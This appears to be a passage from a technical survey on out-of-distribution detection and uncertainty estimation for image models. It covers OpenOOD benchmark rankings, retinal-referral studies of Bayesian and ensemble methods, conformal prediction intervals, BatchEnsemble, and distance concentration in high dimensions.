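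The same problem appears in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear rule to the features of trained classifiers and found that it mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. With ImageNet-1K as ID, the rule's AUROC averaged 98.91% over 11 networks when it was fitted on half of an OOD dataset and tested on the other half. This fell to 91.65% when the rule was fitted on other OOD datasets instead. With CIFAR-100 as ID, AUROC fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the 80.84% from a score that used no OOD data.

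Lee and Kang found no inflation from lighter tuning, in which they chose a single constant using the OOD images that OpenOOD reserves for tuning. Most detectors in OpenOOD have only a few settings, so tuning probably does little to inflate its results.

### The maximum logit with many classes

The datasets in OD-test had at most 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used datasets with more classes in the 2022 version of their paper on scaling. They compared the maximum logit with the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K, on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scenes, and on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes. ImageNet-21K has about 22,000 classes. They used networks trained on a cleaned version of it.

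| ID data | Maximum softmax, mean AUROC (%) | Maximum logit, mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.08 | 90.22 |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Places365 | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-21K | 54.6 | 63.2 |

On CIFAR-10 the two scores are almost tied, so testing only on that dataset would give no reason to prefer the maximum logit. The rows use different OOD images, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder each dataset is. The averages for ImageNet-1K and Places365 also include artificial images, such as random noise and coloured blobs. Much of the gain on Places365 comes from the blobs, with a rise from 72% to 98%, compared with a rise from 61% to 64% on photographs of other kinds of scenes.

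Hendrycks and colleagues collected over 700,000 photographs of species that are not among ImageNet-21K's classes. Neither score detected these images well. They report that the maximum logit did better on every group of species with all three networks, but their own results for mammals show it doing slightly worse with two of the networks, and neither score beat chance on mammals with any of the three.

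The maximum logit improved most over the maximum softmax probability on photographs that contain several objects. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 70.7% for the maximum softmax probability. Softmax divides the probability between a dog and a bicycle in the same picture, but their logits can both be high.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance with 1,000 classes, but they kept getting numerical errors from the covariance matrix.

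### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues ran the same detectors on small and large images under one protocol. Besides the scores defined earlier, their comparison includes several newer ones:

- Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so that directions common to all classes count for less.
- ViM combines information from the features and the logits.
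- ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy.
- ASH, short for activation shaping, removes most of the smaller values in a late layer before the network computes its logits.
- GradNorm uses the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its prediction uniform.

The table gives AUROC in percent, with each detector's near-OOD rank among 19 post-hoc methods in brackets.

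| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.64 (1) | 71.10 (15) | 92.96 | 90.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 (2) | 76.99 (4) | 92.20 | 86.38 |
| ViM | 88.68 (3) | 72.08 (14) | 93.48 | 92.68 |
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 (5) | 76.02 (7) | 90.73 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 (7) | 75.89 (8) | 91.21 | 89.47 |
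| Maximum logit | 87.52 (8) | 76.46 (6) | 91.10 | 89.57 |
| ReAct | 87.11 (9) | 77.38 (2) | 90.42 | 93.67 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 (10) | 55.44 (17) | 89.72 | 74.25 |
| ASH | 75.27 (16) | 78.17 (1) | 78.49 | 95.74 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 (19) | 72.96 (13) | 57.55 | 90.25 |

Near-OOD detection is clearly worse on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10. AUROC is lower for 16 of the 19 methods, and the average falls from 80.5% to 70.8%. The k-nearest-neighbour detector misranks about 9 in 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD image on CIFAR-10, and about 29 in 100 on ImageNet-1K. The Mahalanobis detector is not much better than chance on ImageNet-1K.

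Far-OOD detection does not generally fall on larger datasets. The best post-hoc result is higher on ImageNet-1K, at 95.74% compared with 93.48%. On ImageNet-1K, the maximum logit outperforms the maximum softmax probability by 4.3 points for far-OOD images but only 0.4 points for near-OOD images.

Near-OOD scores fall on ImageNet partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets into near and far by difficulty rather than by content. The same sorting raises the far-OOD scores.

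An average over several test sets can also hide large differences between them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 74.25% for the Mahalanobis detector on far-OOD images. Its AUROC was 63.67% on iNaturalist's plant images, 69.27% on OpenImage-O and 89.80% on Textures.

Methods that change how the network is trained lost their lead on ImageNet-1K. RotPred, which also has the network predict how far an image has been rotated, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.68% on CIFAR-10, higher than any post-hoc detector, but only 76.52% on ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm, which keeps the size of the logits constant during training, fell from 92.33% to 74.62%. Outlier exposure, which trains the network on a separate collection of OOD images, had the best CIFAR-10 result, 94.82%. Zhang and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet-1K because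 they could hardly find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets.

These results are for ordinary ID photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors lost more than 10 further points of near-OOD AUROC on the full-spectrum version of ImageNet-1K, which includes altered ID pictures. A detector for 1,000 classes therefore has trouble detecting new classes and also wrongly flags some pictures of familiar ones as OOD.

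### Do rankings carry over?

A general fall in scores would matter less if the best detector on CIFAR-10 were still the best on ImageNet-1K. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and there are $n$ methods without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

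Of the 20 post-hoc methods in OpenOOD v1.5, 19 have near-OOD results on both datasets. The k-nearest-neighbour detector falls from 1st to 15th, which contributes $14^2 = 196$ to the sum. ASH rises from 16th to 1st and contributes $15^2 = 225$. The squared differences of all 19 methods add up to 824, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 824}{19 \times 360} \approx 0.28$$

This correlation is weak. With 19 methods, it would have to reach about 0.46 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. A CIFAR-10 ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for ImageNet-1K.

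The correlation depends heavily on two methods, ASH and the k-nearest-neighbour detector. They account for just over half of the sum, and the correlation among the other 17 methods is about 0.55. Some of the smaller changes in rank are also noise, since the methods ranked 4th to 9th on CIFAR-10 are within one point of each other and repeated training runs vary by a few tenths of a point. Noise can't explain the two largest changes, because the k-nearest-neighbour detector is 15 points ahead of ASH on CIFAR-10 and 7 points behind it on ImageNet-1K.

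The rankings of simple scores computed from the logits change much less. The maximum softmax probability goes from 5th to 7th, energy from 7th to 8th, and the maximum logit from 8th to 6th. All three are acceptable choices on both datasets, though never the best.

### How much is due to the network?

Zhang and colleagues also used a different network for each dataset. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet-1K, they used a publicly available ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. The ResNet-18 is 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet-50 is 76% accurate on ImageNet-1K. Any of these differences could change the scores or the rankings.

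The ImageNet-200 benchmark provides a partial check because it uses ImageNet photographs and the same OOD test sets as ImageNet-1K, but with a ResNet-18. The 19 methods average a near-OOD AUROC of 76.7% on it, so about four of the ten points lost between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K are lost before the switch to ResNet-50. The other six are lost when both the network and the number of classes change, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

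The correlation between the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 is about 0.53, even though both use a ResNet-18. Between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K it is about 0.83, even though the network changes from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. The dataset therefore seems to affect the ranking more than this change of network does.

A bigger change of network can overturn the ranking of methods. ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc methods on ResNet-50, did much worse when Zhang and colleagues applied them to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on transformers than on ResNets.

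Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, report an even more extreme case. They tested a version of ASH on five far-OOD sets with ImageNet-1K as ID. Its average AUROC was 85.96% on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, but 16.52% on Swin-B, a transformer. A value that far below 50% means the score still separates ID from OOD images but ranks them in the wrong order, usually rating an OOD image as more familiar than an ID image. A user with no OOD data could not detect this reversal. The maximum softmax probability reached 81.84% on the same Swin-B.

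The k-nearest-neighbour detector also improved with better features. Many networks average each feature over the whole image, which discards information about how much it varies across the image. Hassan and colleagues added this information back, and the detector's average AUROC on Swin-B rose from 86.96% to 91.59%.

The Mahalanobis distance can work well on large images, even though one version of the detector scored only 55.44% on ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD table. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) makes one change to the method, scaling each feature vector to length one before computing the distances. Averaged over a large set of ImageNet networks, this version had the lowest FPR95 of all the detectors compared, 7 points lower than ViM, the previous best, and it did especially well on the strongest networks.

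### ImageNet results in 2026

The strongest networks now do far better on ImageNet-1K than any method in the OpenOOD v1.5 table. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks with 21 post-hoc detectors each. The table shows three of the networks:

- ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K
- DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and learned its features from about 1.7 billion images without labels
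- EVA-02-L, which learned first without labels, then from the labels of ImageNet-21K and finally from those of ImageNet-1K

The FPR95 column treats ID as the positive class.

| OOD test set | ResNet-50, AUROC (%) | DINOv3-7B, AUROC (%) | EVA-02-L, AUROC (%) | EVA-02-L, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 78.3 | 85.5 | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| NINCO (near) | 86.5 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 16.9 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 93.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 1.2 |
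| Textures (far) | 91.2 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 21.2 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 91.9 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 5.8 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 74.2 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 65.0 |

EVA-02-L averages 94.7% on the two near-OOD sets, higher than the 90.64% that the best post-hoc detector reaches on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Good near-OOD detection is evidently possible on large images with many classes.

These figures are upper bounds, because each one comes from whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that test set, and a user has to choose a detector without seeing the test results. However, some of the sets contain a few images of ImageNet classes, which lowers the scores.

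Most of the progress seems to come from better networks. ResNet-50 averages 82.4% on the near-OOD sets, even when the best of 21 detectors is chosen for each set. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82.16% with ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training image. Newer detectors have barely improved ResNet-50's result, while EVA-02-L scores 12 points higher.

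On SSB-hard, however, some of the improvement may come from training on the "new" classes. SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K categories, and five of the eight networks, including EVA-02-L, were trained on ImageNet-21K labels. All five scored higher on SSB-hard (85.9% to 92.7%) than the other three (78.3% to 85.5%). On NINCO, which is not drawn from ImageNet-21K, DINOv3-7B nearly matches EVA-02-L without training on those labels. The networks differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

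Many recent detectors use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, without any training on ImageNet labels. Some detectors also give it "negative" names, for things outside the ID classes, and flag an image that fits those names better than the ID class names. *TINS* (2026), one such detector, has an AUROC of 99.93% on iNaturalist, which leaves almost no room for improvement, but only 81.38% on SSB-hard.

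CLIP also lets us compare small and large images with the same network. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gets an AUROC of 91.81% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. With ImageNet-1K as ID, it gets 80.24% on SSB-hard and 84.16% on NINCO, which is 8 to 12 points lower. But the same detector gets only 84.19% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, about the same as on NINCO, so small images alone don't guarantee a high score.

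The hardest test set in the table is Fi-ImageNet-1K, the 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set. EVA-02-L accepts 65% of them as ID, and no combination of the eight networks and 21 detectors gets below 64.4%. CLIP-type models do better with suitable negative names. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 classes similar to each ImageNet class, and using these as negative names lowered FPR95 from 71.8% to 51.3% for SigLIP 2, the best of the CLIP-type models.

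Giving SigLIP 2 the correct names of the objects in the test images lowered FPR95 to 6.0%, so the model's features are good enough to separate nearly all of these images from the ImageNet classes. The detector otherwise lacks these names, and in real use nobody can list every unfamiliar thing that will appear in a model's inputs.

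## Do uncertainty estimates that do well on small tables work on real images?

For years, researchers compared Bayesian and ensemble methods mainly on the small UCI tables. Several studies have since tested the same methods on real images and have reached different conclusions about which ones still work well.

### Referring retinal photographs to a doctor

Filos and colleagues trained networks to recognise sight-threatening diabetic disease using 35,126 retinal photographs, a fifth of them kept for validation. They then referred each network's least certain cases to a doctor and measured its performance on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, the referred cases contain more than their share of the errors, so performance on the remaining cases rises.

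The comparison covered Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, deep ensembles and an ensemble of dropout networks, along with two controls. One control referred cases at random. The other was a single network that counted a case as uncertain when its probability of disease was near 50%. It was the dropout network with dropout switched off at prediction time, so any difference between it and Monte Carlo dropout comes from the 100 random runs that Monte Carlo dropout averages.

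Filos and colleagues tuned each method separately and trained nine models per method from different random seeds. They used networks with about 2.5 million parameters. Mean-field variational inference would normally need twice as many, so they gave it narrower layers. The 2.5 million seems to be the count for each network, so an ensemble would have had several times as many parameters in total.

They tested the models on photographs from the same American source and on the set from India. The table shows performance in percent without referral and after the model refers half of the cases. AUROC here measures diagnosis, not OOD detection. It is the probability that the model ranks a random eye with sight-threatening disease above a random eye without it.

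| Method | Accuracy, familiar source | AUROC, familiar source | Accuracy, India | AUROC, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 → 92.4 | 82.5 → 88.1 | 79.4 → 87.1 | 77.2 → 82.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 → 91.3 | 82.1 → 87.8 | 78.6 → 84.1 | 74.0 → 79.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 → 89.9 | 81.8 → 87.2 | 78.8 → 84.3 | 76.2 → 80.8 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 → 88.1 | 82.1 → 86.6 | 77.2 → 81.1 | 74.5 → 77.8 |
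| Single network | 84.2 → 86.1 | 82.0 → 84.9 | 76.5 → 77.5 | 73.8 → 76.3 |
| Random referral | 84.2 → 84.8 | 82.0 → 81.8 | 76.9 → 76.9 | 74.4 → 74.1 |

On the familiar source, all the methods start with nearly equal accuracy, so the differences after referral mostly reflect the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Random referral barely changes accuracy, while referral by uncertainty raises it by 1.9 points for the single network and 6.8 points for dropout. The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only 19.2% of these test photographs show sight-threatening disease, and a model that never diagnosed it would be right 80.8% of the time.

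### Did methods overfit to the UCI tables?

Filos and colleagues conclude that some methods that do well on UCI "overfit" their uncertainty to those datasets and do worse than simpler methods on the retinal photographs. Their main example is mean-field variational inference, which did better than dropout on UCI but worse on the photographs. In 2016, Thang Bui and colleagues combined UCI results from several papers into average ranks, where lower is better. Mean-field variational inference had an average rank of 7.5, the best of the neural network methods, while dropout was second to last at 12.1.

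But the same paper also lists UCI log-likelihoods for three of the methods on nine tables, taken from other publications, and these disagree with its other UCI results. Mean-field variational inference has the best log-likelihood on one table and the worst on seven. Deep ensembles are best on six and dropout on two, though some of the leads are within the margin of error. Going by these figures, mean-field variational inference was the weakest of the three on both UCI and the retinal photographs, so its ranking did not reverse. The disagreement between the two sets of UCI results is a problem for UCI rankings in general, but it is not evidence of overfitting.

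Mean-field variational inference didn't fail on the retinal photographs either. On the familiar source, its AUROC after referral was 86.6%, compared with 87.2% for the deep ensemble and 87.8% for dropout, and the margins of error of about one point overlap. The gap was clearer on the Indian photographs, where it reached 77.8%, compared with 80.8% for the ensemble and 79.9% for dropout. Even there, referral raised its accuracy by 3.9 points, about as much as on the familiar source, but raised the single network's by only 1.0.

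The argument about computation is stronger. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also ranked near the top of the neural network methods in Bui's list, but Filos and colleagues point out that it could not run on data of this size. Ranking methods on tables with a few hundred rows doesn't reveal this limit.

### The same disease with a larger network

Band and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters as the earlier network. They processed the photographs differently, tried at least 32 combinations of settings for each method and task, and trained the chosen combination with six random seeds. Each deep ensemble had three networks. The table has the same layout as the previous one.

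| Method | Accuracy, familiar source | AUROC, familiar source | Accuracy, India | AUROC, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 → 97.4 | 91.4 → 95.3 | 86.8 → 88.1 | 94.0 → 87.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 → 97.2 | 90.3 → 91.7 | 87.5 → 92.4 | 94.2 → 91.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7 → 94.5 | 83.3 → 85.5 | 84.1 → 92.1 | 91.4 → 93.8 |
| Radial Bayesian network | 74.2 → 81.8 | 83.2 → 88.9 | 71.8 → 81.5 | 90.7 → 82.0 |
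| Single network | 88.6 → 95.9 | 87.4 → 91.1 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 92.2 → 80.1 |

Dropout is again ahead of mean-field variational inference on the familiar source, but the order after referral is reversed on the Indian photographs. There, mean-field variational inference has the highest AUROC in the table and is the only method whose AUROC rises with referral. When the models refer 70% of the cases, dropout falls to 65.3% and the deep ensemble to 67.4%, while mean-field variational inference is at 93.0%. In the earlier study, referral improved every method on photographs from the same Indian collection.

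Accuracy and AUROC can move in opposite directions because a model that refers only its uncertain cases to a doctor keeps its confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives four diseased eyes probabilities of disease of 90%, 80%, 70% and 2%, and gives six healthy eyes 3%, 3%, 4%, 30%, 55% and 60%. With a cut-off of 50%, it is right about seven of the ten, and its AUROC is 18/24, or 75%. If it refers the five cases closest to 50%, the diseased eyes at 90% and 2% and the healthy eyes at 3%, 3% and 4% remain. Its accuracy rises to four out of five, but its AUROC falls to 3/6, or 50%. Missing the diseased eye at 2% is the most dangerous kind of error, because no doctor will look at that eye.

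Band and colleagues describe most methods as failing on the Indian photographs. This is true when measured by AUROC, but every method in the table still gains accuracy when half of the cases are referred. A hospital that checked only the AUROC without referral would see no problem, because every method scores higher on the Indian photographs than on the familiar ones. They tested whether the different share of diseased eyes explained this and found that it did not.

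The ranking changed again in their other task, which tests models on more severe disease than in their training data. With half of the cases referred, dropout classified about 99.5% of the rest correctly, compared with about 93.2% for the single network and 86.7% for mean-field variational inference. So even with the same ResNet-50, the best method depends on the shift.

The models' uncertainty also did badly as an OOD detector. When Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to separate Indian photographs from familiar ones, dropout had an AUROC of 37.6% and the deep ensemble 41.7%. Both are below chance, so these models were usually more certain about the Indian photographs. Mean-field variational inference reached 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

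All these results come from models tuned without any Indian photographs. In another experiment, Band and colleagues used a small set of Indian photographs to choose each method's settings, but not to train the models. Both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates on the Indian test photographs improved markedly. Some of the apparent difference between methods may therefore come from settings that happened to suit the shift.

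### Radial Bayesian networks

Mean-field variational inference has a specific difficulty with large networks, and *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* proposes a fix for it. To train such a network, one repeatedly draws its weights from independent Gaussians. With $D$ weights, a draw is

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_D)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The length of $\epsilon$ is close to $\sqrt{D}$. For 2.5 million weights, that is about 1,581, and nearly every draw falls within two or three units of this value. Draws almost never land near the mean $\mu$, even though the density is highest there. Farquhar calls this thin shell a "soap bubble". Because the draws are so spread out, the gradients that guide training become noisy.

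The radial method keeps the random direction but draws the distance separately:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert}\,|r|, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The distance is now below 1 about two thirds of the time, no matter how many weights there are. The problem here comes from the number of weights, so it would also occur on a small table if the network were large enough. The standard UCI protocol uses only 50 hidden units, so the problem doesn't appear there.

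The radial method did worse on UCI than methods that need more compute, but Farquhar could train it on retinal photographs. The original paper reports that it beat dropout and deep ensembles on a medical imaging task and that it was not sensitive to its settings. It would be a good example of a method whose UCI results understate how well it works on real images.

However, Band and colleagues could not reproduce this success. Their radial networks were 74.2% accurate on the familiar source, which is lower than the accuracy of never diagnosing sight-threatening disease. Farquhar had contributed to the code, so a misunderstanding of the method probably doesn't explain the result. The networks' AUROC of 83.2% was almost the same as that of ordinary mean-field variational inference, so they ranked patients about as well but put many of them on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off.

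The radial networks also show why good OOD detection is not enough. An ensemble of three radial networks separated severe from milder disease by entropy better than any other method, with an AUROC of 79.7%. But it was right about only 54.4% of the severe cases, compared with 86.4% for a single dropout network.

### Prediction intervals on eight image datasets

Gustafsson and colleagues used their eight image datasets to test ten methods that give 90% prediction intervals. Each dataset has 6,592 to 20,614 training images, all scaled to 64 × 64 pixels. Two datasets are synthetic (counting cells and estimating a chair's angle), and six contain real images. Every method used a ResNet-34.

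Five of the methods give an interval for every image. One of these is conformal prediction, which turns any model $f$ into a method with intervals:

1. Train $f$ on the training data.
2. Compute the absolute error $|y_i - f(x_i)|$ on separate calibration data.
3. Find the value $q$ that 90% of these errors do not exceed.
4. For a new input $x$, give the interval from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$.

The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, even if the model is poor. Suppose there are 99 calibration errors and $q$ is the 90th smallest. If the new data point is exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every order of the 100 data points is equally probable, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that the error is in one of the first 90 places and the true value is inside the interval.

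Under a distribution shift, the new error no longer has an equal chance of taking each place. For example, a model that estimates heart volume might make larger errors on full hearts than on contracted ones. If $q$ comes from images of contracted hearts, the error on a full heart will land in the last ten places more than 10% of the time, so the 90% guarantee holds only for contracted hearts. Calibrating on labelled images of full hearts would restore the guarantee, but this requires knowing about the shift in advance and having the labels.

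Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted the other methods' intervals in a similar way, so that each method had exactly 90% coverage on the validation images. The table shows the five methods' results on the test images.

| Task | Change between training and test | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | None | About 90% |
| Counting cells | 50–150 cells in training, 1–200 in testing | 59% for an ensemble of Gaussian models |
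| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of brain tumours | Other scans, split at random | 82–89% |
| Volume of the heart | Contracted to full hearts | 60–80% |
| Size of skin lesions | Austria to Australia | At most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other hospitals and staining | Mostly 55–70% |
| Area of buildings | American cities to rural Europe | At most about 81% |

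None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. Ensembles did best overall, although conformal prediction was clearly ahead on cell nuclei. When Gustafsson and colleagues gradually narrowed the range of cell counts in the training images and kept the test range the same, coverage fell at each step. It also fell when they left a gap in the middle of the training range, as the UCI gap splits do.

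The other five methods can decline to answer. One fits a mixture of four Gaussians to the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features have a low density under that mixture, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the validation images. On the shifted cell counts, this raised the coverage of a single Gaussian model from 54% to 89%. The method answered for about 54% of the images. The training range includes about half of the possible counts, so the method probably rejected most of the images outside that range.

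On the heart images, the same method rejected 29% of the test images but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. It generally worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets but helped only a little on the real ones. Neither image size nor the network can explain this difference, because all the images are 64 × 64 pixels and the network is the same. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model. Another possible explanation is that the images with unusual features were not the ones with large errors. Unfamiliar inputs and errors may coincide more closely in the synthetic datasets, where only the quantity to be predicted changes.

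### One method on tables and on images

BatchEnsemble, a cheap substitute for a deep ensemble, has had opposite results on tables and images. Its members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and each member $i$ rescales it with two short vectors of its own:

$$W_i = W \odot r_i s_i^{\top}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

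In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tables and time series. They created a shift in the tables by moving rows with extreme values in two important columns from the training set to the test set. On a table of Californian data, the typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both kinds of ensemble, and to about 0.54 for dropout and a single network.

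BatchEnsemble matches the deep ensemble less closely on epistemic uncertainty. On the shifted Californian data, the variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.386 in the deep ensemble, but only to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble. The larger rise was not necessarily better, because an error of 0.18 corresponds to a variance of about 0.03. Both ensembles greatly overestimated their errors, the deep ensemble by more.

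*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested BatchEnsemble on images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It measured calibration on ordinary and heavily corrupted test images, and OOD detection on SVHN.

| Method | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC on SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 89.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 88.8 |
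| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 88.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 92.4 |

BatchEnsemble is close to the single network on all three measures. Its members hardly disagree, even on house numbers, where their disagreement was 0.010 compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble.

Two other results complicate the conclusion that BatchEnsemble works on tables but fails on images. Its inventors, Wen, Tran and Ba, reported good results on images in 2020. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results largely to scale, since the original study used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. They also found nearly identical members in a small three-layer network trained on MNIST digits, so the lack of disagreement does not depend on large images or a large network.

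### Uncertainty about each pixel

Segmentation models label every pixel, for example as tumour or not, so they give an uncertainty for each pixel. Medical datasets sometimes include outlines from several doctors, which show where the image itself is ambiguous. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) used 20 retinal images in which two people had marked the blood vessels. The two disagreed mostly near the vessels' edges, but the model's uncertainty was close to chance on the disputed pixels.

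Doctors can also disagree about whether there is anything to outline. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in a widely used collection of lung scans with outlines by four radiologists, most of the disagreement is about whether a nodule is present. If two radiologists outline a nodule and two leave the image blank, each pixel of the nodule has a 50% chance of being marked. The uncertainty should then be high across the whole nodule, and a map that shows uncertainty only along the edge would miss the disagreement.

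Some methods produce maps of this kind. *VIDS-Seg* (2026) compared three methods for outlining the left ventricle in heart ultrasound, with infants as the unfamiliar group. The outlines were about equally accurate, but the maps differed. In one infant's scan, PHiSeg's entropy was confined to a narrow border and had a correlation of only 0.07 with the errors, while a deep ensemble reached 0.44 and the new method 0.62. A single scan is weak evidence for ranking the three, but it shows that methods with similar accuracy can have very different uncertainty estimates.

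### What changes between a table and a photograph

If a method ranks lower on retinal photographs than on the UCI datasets, any of several differences could be responsible. The amount of data and the input dimension are different, and the network grows from one small hidden layer to a convolutional network with millions of parameters. The task changes from predicting a number to choosing between two classes, and the score changes from log-likelihood to performance after referral.

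Tests of new methods do not always make it easier to compare uncertainty estimates on small tables and real images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* tests its method on three UCI tables with a linear model and on images with only 500 to 5,000 training examples. Its main results on these real datasets are accuracy and root mean squared error, which measure the quality of the predictions, not of the uncertainty estimates.

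The two retinal studies cover the same disease and take their photographs from the same source, yet they rank mean-field variational inference differently on the Indian set. Differences in the network, image processing and tuning are therefore enough to change a ranking, even when both studies use images. Gustafsson and colleagues used the same image size and network for their synthetic and real datasets, but rejecting unusual inputs worked on only one of the two groups. None of these studies varied the input dimension while keeping the data, network and task fixed.

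## What does high dimension do to distances, covariances and densities?

Suppose the ID data follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Distances and densities then have short formulas, and we can isolate the effect of dimension by changing only $d$.

### Distances in many dimensions

The squared length of a point is the sum of $d$ squared coordinates. It has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, so its relative spread is

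$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance from the centre has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its mean. This ratio is 1 at $d = 2$, about 0.05 at 784 (an MNIST digit) and 0.004 at 150,528 (an ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels). Points in the plane therefore lie at very different distances from the centre, while nearly all points in 150,528 dimensions lie within two units of a sphere of radius 388. The same "soap bubble" effect makes mean-field variational inference hard to train.

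Distances between points behave the same way. The table shows typical distances from a new point to the nearest and farthest of 1,000 stored points from the same Gaussian.

| Dimension | Nearest point | Farthest point | Farthest divided by nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 4.8 | about 80 |
| 784 | 36.8 | 42.4 | 1.15 |
| 3,072 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 1.07 |
| 150,528 | 545.9 | 551.5 | 1.01 |

At the highest dimension, the nearest neighbour is only 1% closer than the farthest point, so it hardly deserves the name.

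A detector could still work if OOD inputs had larger distances than ID inputs. Suppose the OOD data have the same spread as the ID data but a mean that lies a distance $r$ away, and the score is the squared distance from the ID mean. The shift adds $r^2$ to the average score in any dimension, while each extra coordinate adds noise. For large $d$,

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sqrt{d + r^2}}\right)$$

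where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $r = 8$, AUROC is almost 100% at $d = 2$, 86% at 784, 72% at 3,072 and 53% at 150,528. A shift of eight standard deviations would be obvious to anyone who looked in the right direction, but the score adds up all directions equally.

High dimension makes OOD data easier to detect if every coordinate carries a little information. If the OOD data have the same mean as the ID data but a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 in each coordinate, AUROC is 55% in two dimensions and 99.6% in 784. Detection depends on how many coordinates differ between ID and OOD data, compared with how many only add noise.

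### When distances remain informative

Distances become nearly equal for many kinds of data, not only Gaussians. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) gave a general condition in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Let $D_d$ be the distance from a query to a random data point in $d$ dimensions. The condition is that, for some $p > 0$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{D_d^{\,p}}{\mathbb{E}[D_d^{\,p}]}\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty$$

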